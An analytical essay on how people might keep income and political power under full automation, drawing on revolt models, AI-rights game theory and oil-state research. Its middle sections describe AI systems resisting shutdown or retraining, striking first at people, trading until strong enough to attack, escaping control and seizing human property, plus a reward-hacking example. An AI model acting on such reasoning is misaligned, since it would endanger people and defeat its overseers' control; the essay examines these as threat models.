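In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) applies the same reasoning to modern capitalism and argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as the danger of revolution requires. His own figures make this hard to believe. In 2019, the Gini coefficients for income before taxes and transfers were almost the same in the United States, Britain and Finland, between 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and transfers, they were 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland. Revolution is surely no more likely in Finland than in the United States, so elections, unions and ideas of fairness probably explain more of the difference.

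Ova's work is more useful on timing. He models people as willing to revolt only after a sharp fall in their living standards, and only until they get used to it:

Length of the dangerous period ≈ (1/γ) × ln(Δ/ε)

Here γ is the speed at which people adapt, Δ is the size of the fall, and ε is the smallest loss that would still make them revolt. If people get used to half of the remaining loss every 1.4 to 3.1 years, and the fall is eight times the smallest loss that would make them revolt, the danger of revolt lasts about four to nine years. A sudden collapse in wages would then be much more dangerous for a government than a slow decline. Rulers could also pay generously for a decade and then let the payments shrink.

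Ova thinks that personalised media also make revolt harder. When everybody hears the same broadcast, each listener knows that the others heard it, but people who get separate feeds may share a grievance without knowing how many others would join a protest. These results come from an independent researcher's model. People can also use the phones on which they get their feeds to organise.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht calls the most cynical position the "thin veneer" view because it treats democracy and welfare as a thin covering over hard bargaining power. He finds it useful but incomplete. Over the last few centuries, societies have spent a growing share of their resources on welfare and charity, and the share kept growing even as armies became smaller and more technical. If welfare depended only on the threat of violence, this change in armies should have reduced it.

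### People who already live without working

State support for pensioners is an objection to the idea that states look after only the people they need. Most pensioners do no paid work, so they can't strike, and few could contribute much to a revolution. Yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich countries. Governments also support people who have never been able to work.

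But pensioners have votes and allies. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many would have to support their parents if the state stopped doing so. Pensioners can also point out that they worked and paid taxes for decades. Leicht thinks today's welfare systems depend on such shared experience, since most people work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help. Under full automation, the few people who owned the machines might never expect to need a basic income, and might come to see those who did as freeloaders. He therefore expects existing institutions to work quite well at first and then slowly deteriorate.

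Pensions are good evidence that votes can protect people who have no economic leverage. Pensioners are only part of the electorate, while people without jobs would be most of it, so they could protect their incomes without anyone's sympathy as long as elections decided who governed. But the evidence from pensions comes from countries where governments still need human workers, soldiers and officials, so it doesn't show whether elections would survive without that need.

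### Whether slight goodwill would be enough

Another objection is that sharing wealth would become so cheap that almost any goodwill would be enough. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay about who would hold power in such a world, estimates that wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before rich donors could afford to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Keeping everyone fed would take far less growth. A 70,000-fold increase is about 16 doublings, which would take eight years if wealth doubled every six months but nearly four centuries at 3% growth a year.

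Competition between owners would not necessarily stop them from giving. An owner who gave away 1% of their fortune every year would be 63% poorer after a century than an equally successful owner who gave nothing. If 0.01% a year were enough to support people, as it could be in a sufficiently rich economy, the difference would be only 1%.

But people don't always pay for something just because it is cheap. Leicht cites the United States, which cut its foreign aid even though the sums were small for such a rich country and the reported benefits were large. He also doubts that a good life would become as cheap as the arithmetic suggests. A coal miner's standard of living in 1900 would cost very little today, but nobody can buy it, because the homes, goods and services on sale have become better and more expensive.

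Voters in a country with large AI companies could at least demand a share of the profits, but people in countries without any would depend on foreign governments they could not vote out, as recipients of foreign aid do now. Leicht notes that existing welfare systems have no way of sharing wealth between countries. Even if sharing were cheap, most of the world's people would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the goodwill of other countries.

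### Securing rights while people still have leverage

Voters could act before they depend on goodwill, while employers and governments still need them. They could write a basic income into the constitution, demand ownership stakes and restrict automated policing. Sahoo proposes budgets that politicians could change only with a supermajority, and a rule that people must deliberate on important decisions themselves. If cutting a payment took a two-thirds majority, just over a third of the legislature could protect it, though the same rule might make the payment hard to raise.

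Sahoo is pessimistic about milder safeguards, such as procedures for contesting an AI system's decisions. In his simulation, they only delay an irreversible loss of human influence, which happens after 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. He derives these figures from his equations rather than from the record of real governments.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. They accept that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes difficult after they have formed parties and gained a place in politics. Automation could make excluding them much easier. A government that cancelled elections today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and a divided army, but under full automation it might face none of these. Written rights would still help, because they give judges and officials a reason to refuse orders and give citizens a clear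 violation to protest, though somebody has to be able to enforce them.

Timing is also a problem, because wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios rise for much of the transition and then collapse. Voters might therefore feel the least need for protection when they are best able to demand it. To address this, Leicht would keep automation from moving faster than institutions can adapt, partly by preserving useful roles for people where AI is weakest, though he doesn't favour stopping AI research. He doubts that full automation is coming, but thinks that if it came and support later faded, people would no longer have the leverage to win it back.

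### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues portray the public as too passive. They describe many ways one loss of influence could lead to another, but few ways it could provoke people to fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after striking for nearly five months, and Dorrell reports that American dockworkers later won protections against fully automated equipment.

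Jedlička also expects countries to develop differently. The European Union has stronger employment rights and social insurance than the United States, and China's ruling party has more control over companies and public debate. He also imagines conflict within countries, between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people who have lost their livelihoods to it.

His most original idea is that the upheaval could come before the technology. He calls this a "social singularity", a point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to change how companies develop it and governments regulate it. For example, parliaments might ban automated police years before anyone could build a fully automated force, in which case predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

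This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly or in the same way everywhere, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep it. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and recent strikes worked because employers still needed the strikers. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, automated security forces might make the unrest easy to suppress, so resistance would matter most if it came early.

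### Owners who fall behind

Some people expect humanity to keep its influence by owning the machines, just as landlords can be powerful without farming. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) thinks this is possible but doubts it would happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people owned everything at the start. Kulveit and colleagues report that he compares such owners to the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

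An old elite can lose power relative to newcomers even if nobody takes its wealth. Suppose landowners start with 90% of a country's wealth, which grows by 2% a year, while newcomers hold the other 10%, which grows by 10% a year. The newcomers catch up after about 29 years, and after 60 years the landowners have less than 9% of the total. The landowners' own wealth has more than tripled by then, so their relative disempowerment has not made them any less comfortable.

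The landowners in this example fall behind because they own the wrong assets. This suggests that universal basic capital could avoid the problem if it gave people shares in every company, including new ones, but people would still need political power to protect those shares.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replies that aristocrats never all shared the same interests. The commenter reasons that some landowners must have done well by investing in mines and railways, and that people today might likewise care more about their own prospects than about humanity's share. The commenter also thinks a peaceful loss of influence would be less troubling if AI systems deserved a say in the future, as our children do. This second argument depends on what we owe to AI systems, and it would be little comfort to people who could not afford food.

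### What would make support last

People could rely on support only if those in power would lose more than they gained by ending it. Today, people can impose such losses by voting and striking. Widespread ownership might give them another way, if the law protected a citizen's stake in the same way as a billionaire's shares. Rich owners would then have reason to oppose a government that confiscated the public's stakes, since it might take theirs next. This protection would be much weaker if politicians could cancel the public's stakes under a separate law, as they can cut a welfare payment.

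No small group could be allowed to control all the machines that police and soldiers use. Suppose a violent crackdown needs the cooperation of ten commanders, and each has a 30% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The crackdown goes ahead only about 3% of the time, because all ten must obey. If one person gives the orders through an AI system and has the same 30% chance of backing down, it goes ahead 70% of the time. Real commanders influence one another, and too many independent forces could make civil war more likely. But a government that needs many people's consent is still harder to turn against the public.

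Finally, voters would need to be able to find out what officials were doing and remove them. The people who count votes and enforce court rulings would need jobs that those officials do not control, and the officials would need to understand the AI advice they followed well enough to answer for it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, and giving citizens AI delegates to represent their interests. They admit that limiting AI's role would often give up some of its benefits, and that companies would try to evade the limits. Because countries compete, the limits would also work better if many countries adopted them together.

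## Game-theoretic models of trade and rights between people and AI systems

Most of the political models assume that AI systems carry out somebody's orders. AI systems with their own goals and enough power to pursue them could also disrupt the transition, so an inclusive transition would have to give them something to lose too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the most detailed case for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that people would be safer if capable AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument requires only that the systems make plans and respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

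### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein start from the problem that developers can't reliably choose an AI system's goals. In one case, developers rewarded a system for hitting targets along a boat race course, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race. A more capable system with an unwanted goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue its goal once off.

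Under current law, an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's has no peaceful way to pursue them. It is its owner's property, so the owner can delete it, retrain it and keep everything it earns, and nobody has to keep a promise made to it. A company would replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. If the system resisted, the police and the government would side with the company, so the system would have reason to treat them as opponents too. Threats of punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off.

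Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, people and AI systems. Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other for good, or ignore the other and get on with its own business. AI systems' payoff comes first in each cell, and people's comes second:

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

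If people ignore the AI systems, the systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, the systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the systems in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

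The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They reflect the assumptions that the winner takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys a lot, and that striking first is a great advantage. The last assumption is the most doubtful, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation better. They also limit the argument to systems of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but could still lose a fight. They think that people could reliably control weaker systems, including today's, and that no law would restrain a system certain to win.

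### Why a right to exist is not enough

One remedy would be to forbid owners to delete or reprogram AI systems. Owners could still make the systems work, but would have to treat them less harshly. In the model, AI systems that submit under this rule get 1,500 and people get 3,500. The systems prefer this to war, which would give them 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the systems alone, which would give people 3,000.

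This peace breaks down if the numbers change a little. People have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the systems from attacking, and must keep more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave the systems alone. Both conditions can hold only if an unopposed attack is worth more than 4,000. AI systems would also have little reason to trust the promise, because people would be giving something up for as long as they kept it.

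### From one contest to repeated trade

Contracts are easier to trust because both sides gain from them. Suppose a seller has goods that are worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who offers to pay 3. If the sale goes through, each ends up with 3. Without courts, the buyer could take the goods and refuse to pay, so the seller wouldn't deliver them. If she can sue for the price and her costs, the buyer does better by paying.

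People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce the contract. But they could make small bargains. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue anyone who damaged it or its property. Corporations, which also aren't human, already have all these rights.

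In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from an attack:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems trade** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer always the better choice, but it is still better for a side that expects to be attacked, so peace depends on trust. If trade is worth 5,001, an AI system should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that people will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights before AI systems are dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would make their intention to cooperate more believable.

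Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade encourages peace between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. About twice as many studies link trade to peace as link it to conflict. However, the people in these studies could expect to remain useful to one another. Britain and Germany also traded heavily before the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein mention as a possible case of a strong country attacking a rising rival before it became too powerful.

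### How much trade peace requires

The figure of 1,667 trades is misleading because, in the model, an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it had to give up its earnings from trade. A real attacker would keep those earnings, so only future trade can give it a reason not to attack.

Future trade is also worth less than trade today to anyone who would rather not wait. Suppose trade with people is worth 2 a year to AI systems, and their discount factor is 0.95, meaning that a gain next year is worth 95% of the same gain now. If trade continues indefinitely, its total value is:

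2 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 40

The AI systems would then do worse by launching an attack that brings a one-off gain of 30. If people have less to contribute and trade is worth only 1 a year, its total discounted value is 20, and the AI systems do better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed before peace is the better choice. But here no number of trades would be enough, because their total value can never exceed 20.

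Peace can also fail long before people stop being useful. If both sides know when trade worth 2 a year will end, the end must be at least 28 years away for the remaining trade to be worth more than 30. A 2% chance each year that trade stops for good has a similar effect, because it lowers the discount factor to 0.931 and the value of trade to about 29. People who expected peace to fail would have a reason to attack first, while they still could.

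The same calculation applies to people deciding whether to take AI systems' property. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights*, one commenter asks why people wouldn't pass a law to confiscate the systems' wealth. Another replies that people would lose more from the end of trade. That is true only while trade is worth more to people than the property. If trade were worth 40 in total to people and AI systems' property grew from 30 to 60, people would then gain more from confiscation than from trade.

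### Whether people would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if human work becomes worthless. People could still sell land and other resources, but only once. The argument therefore relies on comparative advantage.

In one thought experiment, an AI system's only goal is to find prime numbers, and it is better than people at everything, including repairing its own computers. If it is short of chips, every chip it uses to steer a repair robot is one it can't use to look for primes, so it might hire people to do the repairs and pay them with medical discoveries. Keeping people alive doesn't use up advanced chips. If the system is short of energy instead, people compete with it for that energy, so it would do better to do the repairs itself, take over the power stations and let people starve.

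Even a shortage of chips protects people less than it seems to, because higher wages reduce what AI systems gain from hiring them. If an AI system paid a nurse as much as a machine would cost, as in Restrepo's model, it would lose almost nothing if she disappeared. If she accepted half as much, it would have more reason to avoid conflict with people, but she would have less to live on.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from improving at some of the tasks people do best. This would keep trade going by preventing full automation, but it would also mean losing whatever the better machines would have produced. Trade could last without such a law if AI systems preferred people to do some kinds of work. Salib and Goldstein speculate that systems trained on human writing might have this preference.

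### Living on property

Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* doesn't depend on people working. In his scenario, people live entirely on income from land, shares and other property. AI systems own property too, and they leave people's property alone because they rely on the same rules to protect their own. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which would benefit if people believed that automation was safe.

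Assadi compares people to the inhabitants of Alaska, who own about $1 trillion of property. The other 49 American states could change the constitution, defeat Alaska in a war and divide up its wealth. They don't, mainly because every other owner would wonder whose property would be taken next, and would work and invest less. He thinks AI systems would reason the same way, even if they felt no affection for people and had nothing to buy from them.

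Filan (2026), in *48*, an interview with Assadi for the podcast AXRP, objects that AI systems could agree to take property only from those who no longer produce anything. Productive systems would have nothing to fear from this rule. Filan adds that Alaskans are not a good comparison because they work. Assadi replies that every AI system will become obsolete when a better one arrives, so a system that expected to live on its savings would not want a rule that let others take property from the unproductive. He also asks why people couldn't be upgraded too, if owners could keep upgrading AI systems so that they never became obsolete.

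Assadi's reply works only for AI systems that expect to own something after their working lives and care about keeping it. A company has little reason to build a system that wants to retire, and Assadi says he has no idea whether AI systems would want to. AI systems might also easily distinguish obsolete machines from people and protect only the machines.

How strongly AI systems would be deterred from seizing people's property depends on how much people own and how far the fear of further seizures would spread. Suppose people own 5 units of wealth for every 100 that AI systems own. If seizing the 5 adds 0.5 percentage points to each system's yearly risk of losing everything, the added risk over 20 years is about 9.5%. The expected loss is about 10, twice the gain. If the seizure adds only 0.1 points a year, the expected loss is about 2, and the systems gain by seizing the property. On this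 argument, people become safer as their share of wealth shrinks, because there is less to take, whereas in Salib and Goldstein's model they become less safe as their contribution shrinks.

### Selective expropriation in history

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the government nationalised industry, took grain from the peasants and banned private trade. In his interview with Filan, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war after losing a world war, so the policy can't explain all of these declines. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who ran the factories and grew the food. This shows the danger of robbing people whose work an economy needs, but a fully automated economy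 would not need people's work.

Cases in which a government robbed one clearly marked group are closer to what people would have to fear. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land, much of which he later sold. The seizure didn't frighten other landowners into giving up farming. Many of them bought monastic land, which gave them a reason to defend what Henry had done. Uganda's economy did suffer badly after Idi Amin expelled its Asian minority in 1972, but that minority had run much of the country's trade.

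In one of two other cases Assadi discusses, the United States in the 1830s forced the Cherokees and other nations off land that treaties had guaranteed them. He argues that this was a mistake even by the government's own standards, because other Native Americans stopped trusting its offers and the wars that followed were costly. But the distrust he describes arose among the likely next victims. White settlers kept buying land and investing, confident that the government would not treat them the same way. People can't take much comfort from the fact that taking their property would be unwise, because it might be taken anyway.

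His second case is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants and removed the survivors from their land. Assadi accepts this as the most plausible example of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. He thinks it was possible because a far more powerful society arrived suddenly and shared no legal system with its victims. Conquerors with a smaller advantage usually took less. Under British rule, for example, some Indian royal families kept their lands until 1948.

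Expropriation can also deter outsiders from trading. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants from families of Jewish origin. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they couldn't recover money they had lent to anyone the Inquisition imprisoned. The Inquisition continued despite the damage to trade.

Assadi is right that seizures can do wider harm, but these cases give little support to the idea that owners will defend everyone's property to protect their own. Owners have often let a government seize the property of a group they could not imagine joining. Because of this, his argument is most convincing if AI systems develop gradually, differ greatly from one another, and share companies and property with people, so that no clear line separates the two. He accepts that it would fail if one system quickly overtook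 everyone else, and he gives a 5 to 10% chance to the kind of rapid software improvement that could cause this. It would also fail if AI systems could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules. He doubts they could, because even very rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to make binding promises.

### When there is enough for everyone

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, offers a different reason for peace in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title refers to Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler argues that if advanced technology could make everyone vastly richer, a deal that benefits every party could be more attractive than competing to take everything. He mainly has rival groups of people in mind, but the reasoning can apply to AI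 systems too.

His argument depends on extra wealth becoming less valuable as a party gets richer. Suppose two parties have 1 each, and each values every tenfold increase in its wealth equally. Cooperation would raise the total from 2 to 2,000. An equal share of 1,000 is worth three tenfold increases, and taking all 2,000 is worth 3.3. If the loser of a fight would keep its original 1, fighting is worthwhile only for a party with more than a 91% chance of winning. If cooperation would raise the total only to 3, a 37% chance would be enough.

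A party that was 99% sure of winning would refuse an equal split of the 2,000, but it would still prefer 99% of the total to a fight. The other party would get 20, which is 20 times what it has now. This is relative disempowerment on good terms, and many people would accept it if they could rely on the deal.

AI systems might not value additional wealth less as they get richer. A system that wanted as many paper clips as possible would care as much about the second thousand as the first, so it would fight for all 2,000 rather than accept 1,000 if its odds of winning were slightly better than even. A party that grew much stronger after the deal could also break it. Drexler's argument gives the parties a reason to make a deal, but they would still need something like repeated trade or shared property rules to make them keep it.

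### How rights could backfire

If AI systems could own property, they might soon own most of it, as Zvi Mowshowitz expects, because they could work day and night, copy themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earned. A reader raised this concern on LessWrong in a discussion of the paper *AI rights for human safety*. An author replied that the outcome depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing something. He or she also pointed out that services that remain slow to produce can take a growing share of spending as other goods get cheaper. Under full automation, this would help people only in services that customers want from a human being.

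The change would begin as soon as the law recognised the rights, because companies would no longer own the AI systems. In Growiec and colleagues' formula, this loss of ownership directly reduces what people get. A government could tax the systems, but taxing them too heavily would leave them with less to lose by attacking.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that rights would also make the economy larger. AI systems with goals of their own would work harder if they could keep what they earned, as human workers do, and unfree labour has tended to hold back innovation. People could be better off with a smaller share of a larger economy. But a company would presumably rather build a system that works hard without pay, if it knew how.

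Salib and Goldstein describe how rights could also make matters worse, because wealth would bring power. A moderately powerful system could trade peacefully, use its earnings to become far stronger, and attack once it had nothing to fear. People would have had some chance of winning an earlier fight. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems keep their rights only if the systems didn't buy weapons or political influence, didn't improve themselves without human oversight, and reported how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much power a system gained from a violation, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone.

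People could also make sure that AI systems would still lose a lot by attacking. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems more than people. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer peace if they could agree on a split that gave each more than 40%. If AI systems had a 99% chance of winning and war destroyed only 1%, they could expect about 98% from fighting, and people could bargain for no more than about 2%.

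Some AI systems might not want anything people could offer. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that systems with unwanted goals may try either to escape or to win legal rights. Rights would give them a reason to choose the peaceful course only if money could buy what they wanted, such as paper clips. Money would be of little use to a system that wanted people dead, or wanted the land and energy people need to live.

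Peace with AI systems would not guarantee that most people had enough to live on. A system looking for computing time would trade with whoever owned the computers. People without computers, land or useful skills might get nothing unless a government taxed the trade on their behalf. Both models also treat people as a single player, although the company that had to give up its AI systems would lose far more than everyone else who became safer.

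### Moral and strategic reasons for including AI systems

The arguments so far for giving AI systems a stake are strategic, based on the harm the systems could otherwise do. There might also be a moral reason. If an AI system could suffer or enjoy its existence, its owner could wrong it even if it couldn't fight back. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness alone would give a system a moral claim or it would also have to feel pleasure or pain, and scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness or such feelings in an AI system.

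Salib and Goldstein think that even people mainly concerned about AI welfare should prefer the strategic argument, because it relies on behaviour, which we can observe, and because people get something in return. Appeals to conscience have a poor record when kindness requires sacrifice, as factory farming shows. Salib and Goldstein add that a system able to earn and spend could look after its own welfare better than people could, since we might not know what was good for it.

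But if welfare is what matters, the strategic argument would protect the wrong systems, because it gives people a good reason to pay a powerful system that feels nothing and no reason to help a weak one that suffers. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any general right to privacy or to improve or copy themselves, because each could make them more dangerous. If those things were important to a system's welfare, denying them would be a moral harm that the model leaves out. In their model of a right not to be deleted, kindness could even be dangerous, because if people left the systems alone instead of exploiting them, the systems could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by remaining peaceful.

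Once people had little to sell and no way to fight back, they would also need others to have moral reasons to support them. An AI system that cared about people for their own sake would not need to profit from keeping them alive. Assadi thinks rights would encourage companies to build systems with good values, since only a system that wanted to repay the cost of its training would hand over part of its wages. But a company could recover its money just as well from a system that was loyal to the company and indifferent to everyone else.

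## Evidence from states that live on oil

Every model of how rulers would treat people they no longer needed depends on guesses about what rulers want. Oil states offer some evidence from real governments, because they come as close as any existing states to doing without their people's work. A small workforce can produce most of an oil state's exports, so the government can pay its bills without taxing most citizens or caring much how productive they are.

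If governments serve their citizens mainly because they need them, oil states should be less democratic than other states and more likely to neglect their citizens. Political scientists have argued about oil's effect on democracy for 25 years. Some oil states look after their citizens lavishly, while others barely look after them at all.

### Comparing countries with each other

The statistical debate began with Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored how democratic each country was from 0 to 10. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points, after allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's score five years earlier. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect, which fits the theory, because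 farming employs many people and brings governments little easy money.

Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, which partly offsets oil's harm to democracy. In Ross's model, a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

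Ross also looked for the reasons. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, as we would expect if taxpayers demand a say. But allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by only 17%. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces. The measures were rough, so taxes may matter more than the 17% figure suggests, but it is still a reason not to assume that democracy must fade once governments stop depending on income tax.

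Many of the biggest oil exporters are monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula, and oil may not be the reason they are undemocratic. When Ross allowed for something distinctive about the peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%. Some political scientists still think that events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa explain what looks like a worldwide link between oil and undemocratic government.

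### Following countries over time

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tried to avoid this problem by following countries over time, using data that began in 1800. They graphed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only 8 of them and to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also analyzed 163 countries, giving each its own baseline and allowing for worldwide changes from year to year, and again found no sign that oil harmed democracy.

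Ross had reported some evidence of this in a footnote to his own paper, where the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he gave each country its own baseline.

The two methods can give different results because they have different sources of error. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in far more than oil, so a comparison of the two may attribute the effects of other differences to oil. Following Saudi Arabia over time removes the influence of anything about the country that never changes. But if a country has had plenty of oil throughout the period, this method also removes the lasting effect of that oil, because that effect is constant too.

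Watching only the oil states creates another problem. Suppose two countries have these scores for democracy out of 100:

| | 1970 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with oil | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Country without oil | 40 | 75 | +35 |

The gap in democracy between the two countries grew from 20 points in 1970 to 45 points in 2000. That 25-point increase is a better estimate of oil's effect than the full gap in 2000, because the 20 points already there in 1970 may have nothing to do with oil. It is also better than looking at the oil state alone, where democracy improved, which could suggest that oil is harmless. The estimate is sound as long as nothing else held the oil state back after 1970.

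### The change after the 1970s

In *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross made this criticism of Haber and Menaldo's graphs. Haber and Menaldo did include countries without oil in their larger calculations, but they assumed that oil had had the same effect for two centuries, which Andersen and Ross thought unlikely. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year, and until the late 1960s foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

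Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they calculated the chance that a country would become democratic in any given year:

| Period | Countries without much oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

The later difference is large. A dictatorship with a 3.70% chance of becoming democratic each year would have a 56% chance of doing so within 22 years, compared with 29% for one with a 1.56% yearly chance. Among countries producing more than $500 worth of oil per person, the yearly chance was 0.74%.

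Andersen and Ross repeated Haber and Menaldo's main calculation, but allowed the effect of oil to change at some point. Oil had a clear negative effect whenever they put the change in 1982 or later, but the size of the effect is much less certain. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in producers' scores after 1984. They accept that they can't prove that government control of oil caused the change. Many dictatorships without oil fell in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons unrelated to oil, although the calculation adjusts for the spread of democracy within each region.

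Later work has mostly supported them. The political scientist Ranjit Lall filled gaps in the data many times with plausible values and found the same harmful effect after governments took control of their oil. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil is associated with less democracy overall, but that the link varies a lot between regions and kinds of institutions. Pooling studies can't correct a mistake that most of them share, so this is weaker support than it may seem. In a review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross calls it a robust finding that oil makes dictatorships last longer. He has a side in the debate, but his argument is the stronger one for dictatorships since about 1980.

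The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is much weaker. Andersen and Ross cite other research that found no average effect. *Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) notes that some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, while others find no such benefit. An oil-rich democracy can fail, as Venezuela's did when its presidents dismantled the checks on their power after four decades of competitive elections. Still, the statistics give more reason to fear that AI revenue would keep dictators in office than that it would bring down an established democracy.

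### Which oil states look after their people

Some writers on AI exaggerate how badly oil states treat their citizens. In *Position*, a paper arguing for research on token taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that live on oil and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income. It is closer to the truth about Venezuela, whose economy shrank by roughly three-quarters after 2013. The paper's case for studying token taxes doesn't depend on the claim.

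Oman is one of the great successes in public health. In 1971, 159 of every 1,000 children born there died young, but by 2010, 9 did. Equatorial Guinea had about as much resource income per person as Oman, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. One autocrat has ruled it since the 1970s, as one did in Oman. Yet most of its people stayed very poor, and 109 of every 1,000 infants still died in 2010.

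These figures come from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote in *The Intelligence Curse*. Eibl and Hertog argue that an autocrat with oil money prefers to share it with a small circle, and pays for schools and clinics when he fears a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, faced a rebellion in the south when he came to power in 1970. This fits the models in which people receive what their threat of revolt is worth, and it suggests that they would receive less if machines did the policing and made revolt less of a threat.

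The amount of money per person also matters. Oil revenue of $50 billion a year comes to $50,000 each for a million citizens, but only $1,000 each for 50 million. A ruler with a million citizens can make all of them comfortable and still keep a fortune. *Is Oil Wealth Good for Private Sector Development?* (Cammett and Diwan, 2019) finds that Middle Eastern autocrats with very little oil per person or a great deal of it tend to protect property and encourage investment, while those in between tend to suppress private companies. Cammett and Diwan think all these rulers are trying to stay in power. If so, the rulers of a country that AI had made enormously rich might treat people more as Qatar's rulers do than as Algeria's do, though the evidence comes from only one region.

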